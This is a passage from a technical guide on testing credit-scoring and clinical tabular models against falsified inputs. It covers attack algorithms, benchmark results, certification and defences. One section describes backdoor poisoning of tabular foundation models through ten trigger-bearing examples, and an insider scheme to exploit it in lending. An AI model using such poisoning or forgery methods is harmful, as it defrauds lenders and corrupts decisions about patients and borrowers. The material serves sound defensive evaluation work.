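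The price of a better credit score comes from piggybacking, in which someone with a good record shares a credit account for a fee. They assume that each purchase averages the buyer's score x with a perfect score of 1, so the remaining gap halves every time. Reaching a score of x′ then costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − x) ÷ (1 − x′))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one purchase, and going on to 0.875 takes another. The paper acknowledges that this is not fully realistic, because only the agencies know exactly how they calculate scores.

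The attack changes one field at a time, picking the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. On the payment data, a budget of $10 got 45% of the records past the model, averaged over a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. A budget of $30 got 57% past. Against the neural network, a successful attack earned $125 on average.

In the bot data, an attacker who could spend $1,000 on each account succeeded for 80% of them, but one who would spend no more than an account was worth succeeded for only 22%. A test that ignores the attacker's gain therefore counts many attacks that would lose money.

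Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training as a defence, which trains the model on altered records with their true labels. When they trained for a fixed budget, an attacker with the same kind of limit profited only by spending more than that budget. If the attacker had $1,000 instead of the expected $10, the profit stayed high. On home loans, fixed-budget training barely helped against attackers who spent more on larger loans, and at one setting it raised their profit. Training that gave each loan its own budget worked better. With the attacker's minimum profit set at $1 million, it cut attackers' success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. The researchers recommend this version when the lender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

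The home-loan results are less convincing than the method. The attacker's gain is taken to be the full loan amount, which fits a fraudster who plans to disappear with the money but not a borrower who exaggerates income and means to repay. With gains that large, almost any forgery seems worthwhile, and the average attack made a profit of $400,000 to $600,000. The price assumed for falsifying income is also doubtful, because a forged payslip for 6,000 probably costs no more than one for 3,856.

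Kireev and colleagues also avoided fields that depend on each other, so their tests did not include a rule like the debt ratio. Ghamizi and colleagues had the bank's real rules but measured changes by distance rather than by what they would cost the applicant. A lender would want a test that uses both the real rules and those costs.

### What the attacker knows and can spend

The formal problem is to determine whether a harmful x′ exists, which does not show whether an attacker could find it. The specification therefore has to include what the attacker knows. The attacker knows everything about the model in a white-box test, only its outputs in a black-box test, and something in between in a grey-box test.

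An applicant who knows the invented lender's formula can immediately calculate the stated income needed for approval, 3,856. One who sees only approvals and rejections can raise the stated income by 100 each time and will succeed on the ninth altered application. Someone who doesn't know the formula and has only one attempt has to guess.

The specification should also include the number of attempts an attacker can make. In Luxembourg, the search kept 40 candidate records for each customer and could use their exact scores through 10,000 rounds. No customer could send a bank that many overdraft requests, so the result is more relevant to someone who has a copy of the model or can build a good imitation. He et al. chose white-box attacks because they show the worst case. This is a sensible place to start, since a model that withstands every permitted change also withstands an attacker who doesn't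 know how it works. But a lender may already have stopped most applicants from finding a successful change by limiting their attempts.

Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender can set the budget from a lower bound on prices, because a model that is robust when forgery costs 200 is also robust when it costs 300. The lender's fraud investigators may know roughly what documents cost and which checks applicants have got around. If they disagree, the tester can run the test at several budgets and report each result. In the invented case, the model fails at a budget of zero if the lender accepts stated income without proof, so the price of forged payslips would not affect the result.

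### Who should sign off the specification

The people who built the model should not be the only ones to approve the specification, because every feature they declare immutable makes the model look more robust. If they declared income, debt payments and months employed immutable, the invented applicant could no longer get approved, and robust accuracy would rise even though the model had not changed.

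In a bank, the team that checks models before use is a natural choice to specify the allowed changes, if it is independent of the developers. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020), written at the Royal Bank of Canada and its research institute Borealis AI, treats adversarial methods as part of validating credit models. But validators may not know what a loan officer can edit or which documents the branch asks for in practice. Underwriters and fraud investigators should confirm which features people can change and how much effort or money each change takes, and the staff who maintain the application software should confirm the constraints on those changes. In a hospital, the laboratory would have to confirm which results someone can alter and which values have to agree.

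They should sign before anyone runs the attack, so that nobody can change the rules to get a better result. Some later corrections are legitimate, because an underwriter may notice that a "successful" application breaks a rule that nobody had written down. The tester should then record the new rule and the reason for it, and run the whole test again. In Luxembourg, the bank supplied the requirements for the search and verified many of the altered records. Another lender could check a sample by entering the records into a copy of its application system to see whether the software accepts them.

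## Attacking the model and reading the result

Once the responsible staff have signed off the specification, the tester needs a program to search for altered records that satisfy it and change the model's decision. Trying every possible record is rarely feasible, because a record with 28 fields and only ten possible values per field could take 10²⁸ forms. An attack program tries a tiny fraction of these, so if it finds few or none that change the decision, the model may be robust or the program may have searched badly.

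*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines two attack programs. CAPGD follows the model's gradient and is fast. MOEVA, a genetic search, is slower but works on more kinds of model. The combination, CAA, runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD has failed.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method takes one step and ignores the constraints. CAPGD takes several steps, ten by default, and tries to increase this quantity:

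L(x) = ℓ(f(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

As before, ℓ is the model's error. Each ωᵢ is a constraint. Its penalty is zero if the record satisfies it and otherwise shows how far the record is from doing so. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original record. A second run starts from a random point within the attack budget, in case the first gets stuck among invalid records.
2. Calculate the direction in which changing each field raises L fastest, and move the record that way.
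3. If the record has moved further than the budget allows, pull it back to the limit.
4. Blend this move with the previous one, in proportions of 0.75 and 0.25, so that the record keeps some momentum.
5. Repair the computed fields. If a constraint says that a field equals a formula, recalculate that field from the others.
6. Remember the record with the highest L so far. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised L, or if the best L has stopped improving.

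Suppose a step raises the income on the invented loan application from 3,000 to 3,300 but leaves the debt ratio at 0.40. The repair changes the ratio to 1,200 ÷ 3,300, or 0.36, so the record is consistent again.

CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records where both older gradient attacks in the comparison failed. Its repairs made the attack more effective on the loan data, where a network called TabTransformer classified 38.3% of the attacked class correctly without repairs and 27.1% with them.

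CAPGD suits models whose score changes smoothly, such as logistic regression, neural networks and tabular foundation models. To calculate the gradient, the tester needs access to the model's internals or a good imitation of the model.

### Breeding altered records

MOEVA needs only the model's scores. It comes from *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, the 2021 study that used Lending Club's public loan records. The program works with a population of altered copies of one record. In each generation, it mixes and randomly changes some copies to make new ones, scores them all and keeps the best.

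It judges each copy by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, the copy's distance from the original record and its total violation of the constraints. Because the program keeps these measures separate, it can retain both a copy that fools the model but breaks a constraint and a valid copy that almost fools the model. Their offspring may fool the model and satisfy every constraint.

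With the default settings, MOEVA produces 100 new copies of a record in each of 100 generations, so it needs about 10,000 scores from the model per record. Like the search in Luxembourg, it therefore simulates an attacker who has a copy of the model. It also needs exact scores, since a bare "rejected" does not show whether a change has brought the record closer to approval.

CAA first runs CAPGD, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. It counts an attack as successful only if the altered record satisfies every constraint and stays within the budget, and the model misclassifies it. Otherwise, it restores the original record and counts it as correctly classified.

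The two programs find different weaknesses. In the experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records, and only MOEVA succeeded on another 953. Against TabTransformer on the loan data, CAPGD reduced robust accuracy to 27.1% in 5 seconds, MOEVA to 10.7% in 124 seconds, and CAA to 7.9% in 83 seconds.

### Results on loans and intensive-care patients

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. One covers 1,220,092 Lending Club loans, with 28 features and 9 constraints, and another covers 91,713 intensive-care patients, with 186 features and 31 constraints. The other three concern phishing, malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

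The benchmark has no dataset on reoffending or pretrial release. *TabAttackBench*, which He and colleagues published a year later, includes COMPAS, but its scores don't account for immutable fields or links between fields. It therefore cannot show how well a recidivism model resists answers that an officer could actually enter.

In these results, accuracy is measured only on unpaid loans and patient deaths, because the attack targets only those cases. The attack starts with unpaid loans that the model has correctly flagged and tries to make them look safe. On the hospital data, it starts with patients who died and tries to make the model predict survival. Clean accuracy is the share of unpaid loans, or of deaths, that the model identifies, and robust accuracy is the share it still identifies after the attack. The loan data includes only loans that Lending Club approved, so applicants the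 company turned down are missing, although they may have had the most reason to misstate something.

The table shows five types of neural network, first with ordinary training and then with adversarial training.

| Data | Model | Clean, ordinary training | Robust, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
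| Loans | RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Loans | VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| Loans | STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Loans | TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intensive care | TabTransformer | 75.5% | 45.9% | 77.3% | 65.1% |
| Intensive care | RLN | 77.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 66.6% |
| Intensive care | VIME | 72.3% | 50.3% | 72.1% | 52.1% |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.7% | 63.8% | 62.6% | 45.2% |
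| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.8% | 5.3% | 98.4% | 58.4% |

The benchmark's main table gives STG's robust accuracy on the hospital data after ordinary training as 50.3%. The benchmark's appendix and the earlier paper both give 63.8%, so the lower number is probably a misprint.

With ordinary training, the five loan models have similar accuracy on unaltered records, between 66.4% and 69.5%. Under attack, their accuracy ranges from 0.0% to 53.6%. A lender choosing by accuracy on unaltered records would have picked TabTransformer, which loses nearly all of its accuracy under attack. STG holds up best. It learns to ignore some fields, which may leave an attacker fewer to exploit.

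On the loan data, adversarial training helped TabTransformer and RLN a great deal but VIME only a little. STG's clean accuracy fell to 15.6%, so it missed most of the unpaid loans. Its overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 78.8%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen an improvement. Four out of five borrowers in the data repaid, so a model that approved everyone would score about 80%.

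The retrained STG model could still rank borrowers by risk. Given one unpaid and one repaid loan, chosen at random, it would rate the unpaid one as riskier 67.9% of the time, down from 70.9% before adversarial training. This suggests the training mainly shifted the scores while the decision threshold stayed the same. A lender could try moving the threshold, but would then have to run the attack again.

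A model can also appear robust because it gives almost everyone the same prediction. On the hospital data, adversarial training seems to have made TabNet much more robust, but its overall accuracy was then only 10.4% because it predicted death for almost everyone, while about 9% of the patients died. One TabNet loan model, which Simonetto and colleagues trained partly on synthetic records, reached a robust accuracy of 100% by flagging every loan as bad. Such a model is useless to a lender, even though no applicant can trick it into an approval.

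### The budget behind these numbers

The main results come from attacks that keep the altered record within a straight-line distance of 0.5 from the original. If every field runs from 0 to 1, an attack could move one field by half its range or four fields by a quarter each. Switching a category would move the record by 1.41 on that scale, which is over the limit. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should check how the software scales categories, because an applicant can change the stated purpose of a loan as easily as the amount.

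The appendix lists the other settings as ten gradient steps and 100 generations of the genetic search. It also describes the loan data differently from the main text, with 47 features and ten constraints instead of 28 and nine. It treats the 19 features that Lending Club controls as immutable and limits each field to the range seen in the training data. These rules are reasonable for an applicant who cannot change the lender's files, but they do not represent a loan officer. The budget is also unrelated to the cost of a forged document.

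### Testing models built from trees

For lenders, the benchmark's main weakness is that it attacks only neural networks, while the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring. CAPGD cannot attack trees directly because it needs gradients, which trees do not provide. A tester can instead use MOEVA, a search-based attack that works directly on trees, or a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the tester trains a neural network on the same task, attacks that network and then gives the altered records to the trees.

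*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports results for both methods on the same loan and hospital data. It attacks a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. The last column of the table shows the most damaging transfer attack and the model it came from.

| Data | Target | Clean accuracy | After direct search | After best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
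| Loans | Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% (VIME) |
| Loans | XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% (VIME) |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 49.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% (TabNet) |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 80.4% | 35.7% | 56.7% (TabICL) |

Records altered to fool VIME fooled the random forest more often than records from a search aimed at the forest itself. A tester who ran only the direct search on the loan data would have measured the forest's robust accuracy as 27.5%, about four times too high. On the hospital data, direct search lowered XGBoost's accuracy much more than any attack transferred from another model. It is sensible to run both kinds of attack and count a record as vulnerable if either succeeds.

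Trees also allow an exact test, because they divide possible records into a finite number of regions and give every record in a region the same score. For example, a model with two trees might reject an application when their scores add up to more than zero. The first tree gives +0.3 for an income below 3,500 and −0.2 otherwise. The second gives +0.1 for less than 24 months in a job and −0.2 otherwise. An applicant with an income of 3,000 and 12 months in the job scores 0.4, so the model rejects the application.

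| Stated income | Stated months in job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3,500 | Below 24 | +0.4 | Reject |
| Below 3,500 | 24 or more | +0.1 | Reject |
| 3,500 or more | Below 24 | −0.1 | Approve |
| 3,500 or more | 24 or more | −0.4 | Approve |

The four rows cover every possible application, so they prove that nobody can get approved by stating an income below 3,500. If the budget allowed an applicant to add at most 400 to an income of 3,000, no attacker with that budget could get this record approved.

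A real model may have hundreds of trees and too many regions to list. A tester can then give the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each branch of a tree becomes a yes-or-no unknown, and the constraints become equations or inequalities. If the solver finishes, it returns either the successful change that uses the least of the budget or a proof that no change within the budget succeeds. It may not finish in a reasonable time on a large model. A rule that divides one changeable field by another is also harder to express than a sum.

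### Attacks on tabular foundation models

Someone could alter either of two inputs to a tabular foundation model, the new record or the labelled examples that come with it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses CAA to attack only the new record. It tests TabPFN (version 2) and TabICL, each with up to 10,000 labelled examples.

On the loan data, the attack reduced TabPFN's accuracy from 59.7% to 9.0% and TabICL's from 59.6% to 10.2%. On the hospital data, TabPFN's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 30.8% and TabICL's from 75.5% to 30.5%. XGBoost's accuracy under attack was 10.3% on the loan data and 35.7% on the hospital data, so the newer models seem about as vulnerable as the tree-based models they might replace.

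These figures are for an attacker who can see the model's weights and its examples. The paper also tests attackers who know less and develop their attacks on their own copy of TabPFN. On the loan data, attacks developed on a copy with the target's exact examples reduced the target's accuracy to 9.2%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when the copy had 10,000 different loans from the same source, and to 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the target's examples. On the hospital data, the equivalent figures were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

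Keeping the examples secret therefore seems to offer some protection for the loan model, but a bank should not rely on it. An attack that used VIME, another model trained on the same collection of loans, reduced TabPFN's accuracy to 9.9% without using TabPFN or its chosen examples.

### Poisoned examples

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) altered the labelled examples instead. They gave 2,000 records of network traffic, each labelled harmless or malicious, to TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL and asked the models to classify new traffic.

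Their strongest attack was a backdoor. They changed ten of the 2,000 examples by setting certain fields to an extreme value and labelling the rows harmless. When they put the same value into malicious records, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of them as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the tampering.

For a bank, the equivalent would be an insider who adds ten invented customers to the example table, gives them all the same odd feature and marks their loans as repaid. Accomplices would then apply with that feature on their forms. Few people would have both the access to the table and the control over new applications that this requires.

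The result may not carry over to lending. The extreme value was 10 on a standardised scale, or ten standard deviations above the average. If incomes averaged 4,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the forger would have to enter an income of 24,000. A simple range check on each field or an underwriter might catch this.

Weaker forms of tampering did much less damage. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious examples as harmless without adding any unusual value, much as a loan officer might mark defaulted loans as repaid. With 10% of the labels corrupted, both models still classified more than 99% of ordinary traffic correctly. At 20%, accuracy was 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL. In another attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include, and this did not consistently reduce accuracy.

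In a separate evasion test, the attack could alter every field of the new record and ignore any rules linking the fields. Nassiri and colleagues acknowledge that some altered records might not correspond to real network traffic. A lender or hospital would need to repeat both tests with its own data and constraints before relying on the results.

### Ways to misread a test

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. In one of the botnet tests by Simonetto and colleagues, CAPGD left TabNet's accuracy at 96.1%, but MOEVA reduced it to zero. RLN seemed to withstand MOEVA at first, with a robust accuracy of 94.0% after 100 generations. Running the search longer on the same model reduced that figure to below 40% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000.

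A tester can look for this problem by running the attack for longer to see whether the result settles, or by raising the budget. Every change that a small budget allows is also possible under a larger one, so true robustness can only stay the same or fall as the budget grows. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the allowed distance from 1 to 5 on the loan data, STG's measured robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The attack must have searched the larger space less effectively, so the second test missed a weakness in at least 10% of the records.

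As in the Luxembourg study, an attack that ignores constraints can make a model look safe once the tester discards the invalid records. In the benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, such an attack left TabTransformer's accuracy on the loan data unchanged at 69.5%. The attack that respected the constraints reduced it to 7.9%.

A test also needs controls. The simplest is to resubmit the unaltered records and check that the model gives the same answers. Random noise is a more informative control. Nassiri and colleagues change each field by a random amount within the attack's limit, then subtract the share of decisions this noise changes from the share the attack changes. The difference is the effect of choosing the changes rather than making them at random. If noise changes nearly as many decisions as the attack, the model is unstable, and ordinary typing mistakes may already be causing wrong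 decisions.

The noise must obey the same constraints as the attack, because otherwise the software will reject many of the random records and noise will look harmless. Testers should also report how many random versions of each record they ran through the model, because trying one version simulates a clerk's careless error, while trying 10,000 is closer to a crude search by someone who wants a different result.

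### Forty changed decisions in 500

Suppose a tester takes 500 past loans that went unpaid and that the model would have correctly rejected. For 40 of them, the attack finds a valid altered version that the model approves. The attack's success rate is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%.

Another sample of 500 loans would probably give a slightly different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

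(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.08, n = 500 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is 5.9% to 10.7%. If the tester drew the loans at random, this is a reasonable range for how often the same attack would succeed on all such loans. If the 500 loans came from one branch, the interval would be a poor guide to the attack's success rate at other branches.

The interval does not account for the possibility of a better attack. The 40 successes are certain, since the tester can show the altered records. For the other 460 loans, this program found no successful alteration within its time and budget, but another attack might. So 8% is a lower bound for this sample, and a stronger attacker might succeed on 15% or 50% of it, which is above the interval's upper end of 10.7%.

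Attacks that start from random points give slightly different results each time. Suppose a tester runs an attack five times on the same 500 loans. Each run succeeds on about 40 loans, but 52 different loans are successfully attacked at least once. The tester should report 52 out of 500, or 10.4%, rather than the average of about 40, because one successful attack is enough to show that a record is vulnerable.

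If an attack fails on all n records, its true success rate may still be above zero. As a quick rule, the upper 95% limit on that rate is about 3 ÷ n, or 0.6% for 500 records. After retraining, the search in Luxembourg succeeded on none of 4,000 new requests, so the limit is less than 0.1%. This limit applies only to that search with those settings.

The reported result also depends on the denominator. If the tester had to go through 700 unpaid loans to find 500 that the model rejected, its clean accuracy on unpaid loans is 500 ÷ 700, or 71.4%, and its robust accuracy is 460 ÷ 700, or 65.7%. A report could truthfully say that the attack failed 92% of the time (460 ÷ 500) or that the model caught 65.7% of the bad loans under attack, and readers would get very different impressions.

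Small samples make it hard to compare models. If the lender retrains the model and the attack then succeeds on 30 of another 500 loans, the rate is 6%, with an interval of 4.2% to 8.4%. That interval overlaps the earlier one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same loans would make the comparison clearer, because the tester could see which individual decisions had changed.

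### What a test report should state

The table shows what an adequate report might contain for an invented lender with a boosted-tree model.

| Item | Example of an adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Model and threshold | The version in use since March, which rejects a probability of default of 20% or more |
| Attacker | An applicant who wants approval and has a copy of the model |
| Fields and constraints | Income, debts and months employed can change. The full list of constraints is attached, with the names of those who approved it |
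| Budget | Up to 200 in forgery costs per application, with further results at 0 and 1,000 |
| Records | 500 unpaid loans that the model would reject, drawn at random from all branches |
| Attacks | Genetic search with 100 and 1,000 generations, five runs of each, and transfer from two neural networks |
| Controls | No decision changed when the tester submitted the same records again. One random valid change per record altered six decisions |
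| Result | 40 of 500 approved by at least one attack, or 8.0% (95% interval 5.9% to 10.7%) |
| Ordinary performance | The model catches 71.4% of unpaid loans and wrongly rejects 24% of repaid ones |
| Validity | The application software accepted all 40 altered records, and an underwriter reviewed them |
| Outside the test | Loan officers who re-enter figures, false identities and poisoned training data |

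The entry on ordinary performance can help readers spot a model that looks robust because it rejects almost everyone. The entry on attacks should include any that failed, and whether the result was still getting worse when the tester stopped. If the tester corrected a constraint partway through testing, the report should give the results from before and after the correction.

The lender should also keep the 40 successful records, the software version and the random seeds, so that someone else can repeat the run. Simonetto and colleagues publish their code, datasets and trained models, so anyone can check their numbers. A bank can rarely do the same, because its records are confidential and a list of successful false applications would help fraudsters. It can still let an independent validator or an inspector rerun the test on its premises and try a stronger attack on the 460 loans where the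 first one failed.

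## Reducing the vulnerability and counting who pays for it

Suppose a lender's test finds 40 false applications that its model would approve. The lender can make the false entries harder to submit, reduce their effect on the score, or retrain the model to resist them. Each remedy has drawbacks, some of which usually affect applicants who told the truth.

### Checking the facts at their source

A lender should usually start by replacing what the applicant types with a record someone else keeps. But checking one field helps little if another is just as easy to falsify. If the lender asked for a payslip, the applicant in the invented loan example could still get approved by leaving out a debt or overstating the months in the job.

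Verification should not make the model less accurate, but the lender may have to refit it. A model trained on overstated incomes discounts the incomes applicants report, so it would treat a verified income as lower than it is.

Verification also takes staff time, delays decisions and loses customers. Someone who is paid in cash may repay reliably but have no payslip to show. Verification fails when the person who checks the record is the one who falsifies it, as in the German transplant clinics, and it does not stop people from using accurate records that belong to someone else.

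### Dropping a field or giving it less weight

If a field is easy to falsify and expensive to check, the lender can leave it out. The effect on performance varies widely. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, a bot detector performed almost as well when it ignored every field an attacker could change, but a home-loan model did little better than guessing.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) object that dropping fields treats each one as either impossible or effortless to manipulate, when most are somewhere in between. In their simulations, excluding the fields that were easiest to manipulate reduced gaming but also removed useful information. In extreme cases, no remaining field predicted well enough to use.

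Reducing a field's weight is a compromise, but standard software may reduce the weight of the wrong field. LASSO, a common regression method, shrinks all the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with two fields, in which the better predictor was also much easier to manipulate. LASSO first dropped the field that was harder to manipulate, because it was fitted to records that nobody yet had a reason to change.

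### Scores that move only in sensible directions

A boosted-tree model can predict a lower risk of default for a lower income. If few applicants with incomes between 2,800 and 2,900 defaulted in the training data, the model might reject someone who reports an income of 3,000 but approve the same person if they understate it as 2,850. Common boosted-tree software lets a developer prevent this with a monotonic constraint, which requires the predicted risk to stay level or fall as income rises.

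The constraint also makes testing easier. If the applicant can add up to 400 to the income, the best lie is always the full 400, so the tester only has to score one altered record. One record is also enough when several fields have separate limits, because the applicant does best by pushing each field to its limit.

A monotonic constraint reduces accuracy little if the real relationship runs in one direction, and it may even remove noise. In medicine, the relationship often changes direction. Sodium, which the attack by Sun and colleagues exploited heavily, is dangerous when it is either too high or too low. The larger limitation is that most people lie in the direction the constraint allows. Overstating income, for example, helps an applicant under a monotonic model just as it did under the old one.

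### Adversarial training

Retraining is worth considering once the lender has dealt with the fields it can check or do without. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to make its average error on past records as small as possible. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in A(xᵢ) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ) ]

Here A(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of record i that satisfy the constraints and stay within the budget, and ℓ is the model's error. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted version that the model gets most wrong. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that do well even on those versions. In practice a program alternates between the two, because each new model has different weaknesses.

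The label yᵢ stays the same throughout, so the permitted changes should include misstating income but not actually repaying a debt.

Melo et al., most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, applied this to online card payments. Their model used about 250 computed features, and a fraudster who changes one payment changes many of them. For example, if a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including a fraudulent 100, the program can calculate exactly that reducing the fraudulent payment to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. If the fraudster waits two hours instead, different payments fall within the past hour, and recalculating everything for each attempted attack would take too long. Melo et al. therefore estimated such changes, using typical values at each time of day for busy merchants and small prediction models for individual cards. They discarded features they could not estimate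 well, which did not noticeably worsen the fraud detector's performance.

They asked fraud experts how hard each change was and turned the answers into costs on a scale of 0 to 100. Faking a location cost 4, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different stolen card 49. The training then went as follows:

1. Train boosted trees on ordinary payments.
2. Take 5% of the fraudulent payments and search for the affordable changes that lower each one's risk score most.
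3. Carry the changes through to the computed features.
4. Put the altered payments into the training data, still labelled as fraud, and add more trees to the model.
5. Attack a separate set of payments to measure progress, and repeat until it stops.

On later payments, moderate attacks reduced the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to random guessing. The retrained models avoided most of this loss but performed 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments. Performance here means how well a model ranks payments while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest ones. A model trained against cheap changes resisted those better than one trained against expensive changes, so assuming a larger attack budget in training isn't automatically safer.

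The attacks in the final test used the same list of changes as the attacks in training, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would resist a fraudster who tries something else. Adversarial training has also failed in other ways on loan data. Kireev and colleagues found that training for the wrong budget could raise attackers' profits, and one of the networks that Simonetto and colleagues retrained missed most unpaid loans.

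### Decision trees that allow for false answers

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found boosted trees even easier to evade than neural networks when the attacker knew everything about the model. This was despite the trees' scores changing in steps rather than smoothly, which might seem to make them hard to attack. The paper's defence, adversarial boosting, adds successful attacks to the trees' training data.

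In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) changed how the algorithm builds each tree. An ordinary algorithm picks the question that best separates the two outcomes, often measured by Gini impurity. If a share p of a group defaulted, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 when half defaulted. The algorithm averages the impurity of the two groups that a question creates, weighted by size, and picks the question with the lowest average. A robust algorithm scores each question as if people had given the most damaging answers they could.

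Suppose there are ten past borrowers, five of whom defaulted, and two possible questions. Three of the low-income defaulters could falsely claim an income above 3,500 without being caught, but nobody can change the bureau's data.

| Question | Borrowers answering yes | Borrowers answering no | Impurity, true answers | Impurity, worst answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is stated income below 3,500? | 4 defaulted, 1 repaid | 1 defaulted, 4 repaid | 0.32 | 0.50 |
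| Does the bureau list a missed payment? | 4 defaulted, 2 repaid | 1 defaulted, 3 repaid | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The ordinary algorithm uses a question about income, and the robust one uses a question about missed payments. If all borrowers answer truthfully, the ordinary algorithm classifies eight of them correctly and the robust one classifies seven correctly. If the three defaulters lie, the ordinary algorithm gets only five right, while the robust one still gets seven.

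If only one of the three lied, the two questions would tie at 0.42. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, present an algorithm called GROOT that lets the user set the share of cases that someone attacks. A lender that expects few liars can therefore lose less accuracy on honest applicants. GROOT also accepts a separate limit on how much an attacker can change each field. TREANT, an earlier method, allows more flexible rules about what an attacker can do, but *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that this makes it slower.

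The evidence that robust trees work is mixed. Chen and colleagues reported consistent and substantial gains. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), a preliminary study on six datasets, found no improvement from robust trees and could not explain why. A lender would have to test the method on its own data before accepting the loss of accuracy.

### What a certificate guarantees

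A failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. A certificate settles this for one record by proving that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ that satisfies Φ and has c(x, x′) ≤ B

A proof of robustness establishes that no permitted alteration within the budget changes the decision. For tree-based models, the mixed-integer solvers used to search for attacks can also produce this proof.

Suppose the lender runs such a solver on the 500 unpaid loans in its test. The attack has already succeeded on 40. The solver certifies 430 of the others and runs out of time on the remaining 30. The true share of vulnerable loans is therefore between 8% (40 ÷ 500) and 14% (70 ÷ 500). The attack alone could establish only the 8% minimum.

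The guarantee covers only the fields, constraints and budget in the specification. A certificate against an applicant who can add 400 to an income doesn't cover a loan officer who can halve the debts. A certificate also doesn't show that the decision is right, since a model that rejects everyone would be certified for every record.

Verification time is the main practical obstacle. The 2025 study found that it grew exponentially with the depth and number of trees, but that boosted trees were far easier to verify than random forests. The Luxembourg bank's forest of 500 trees would probably be hard to verify. A lender should therefore decide whether it wants certificates before it chooses a type of model.

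### People who respond to the rule

Applicants can change their behaviour once a lender changes its model. Retraining on newer data, the usual response, can leave the model alternating between the same weights. Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to illustrate this problem. People manipulated the most heavily weighted behaviour, retraining moved the weight to another behaviour, people manipulated that one instead, and the next round of retraining moved the weight back. The squared error alternated between about 4,200 and 1,490, compared with 6.9 for a rule that anticipated people's response. Retraining did much better in simulations using data from real phone users, where it nearly matched the anticipating rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

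*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, treats the problem as a game. The institution publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if a better decision is worth more to them than the cost of the change. The institution should choose the rule that will work best after people have responded. For example, if it wants borrowers with a true score of at least 60, and people will add up to 10 points to qualify, it might publish a cut-off of 70. According to a summary by Björkegren and colleagues, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for certain kinds of cost function.

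Björkegren and colleagues turned this theory into a method that a lender could fit to data. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by z units costs a person ½cz². The person gains βz − ½cz², which is largest at

z = β ÷ c

People change a behaviour more when the change brings a larger reward and is easier to make. The method chooses the weights that predict best after everyone has made these changes. If everyone changed by the same amount, the institution could subtract it. But people differ in how easily they can manipulate their behaviour, so a heavy weight on an easily changed behaviour makes the score partly a measure of skill at gaming.

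### The experiment in Kenya

To test the method, Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 people in Nairobi a smartphone app similar to those digital lenders use to score borrowers by their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to traits the app predicted, such as income and intelligence.

In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others they earned money for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found changes about twice as easy as one at the 10th.

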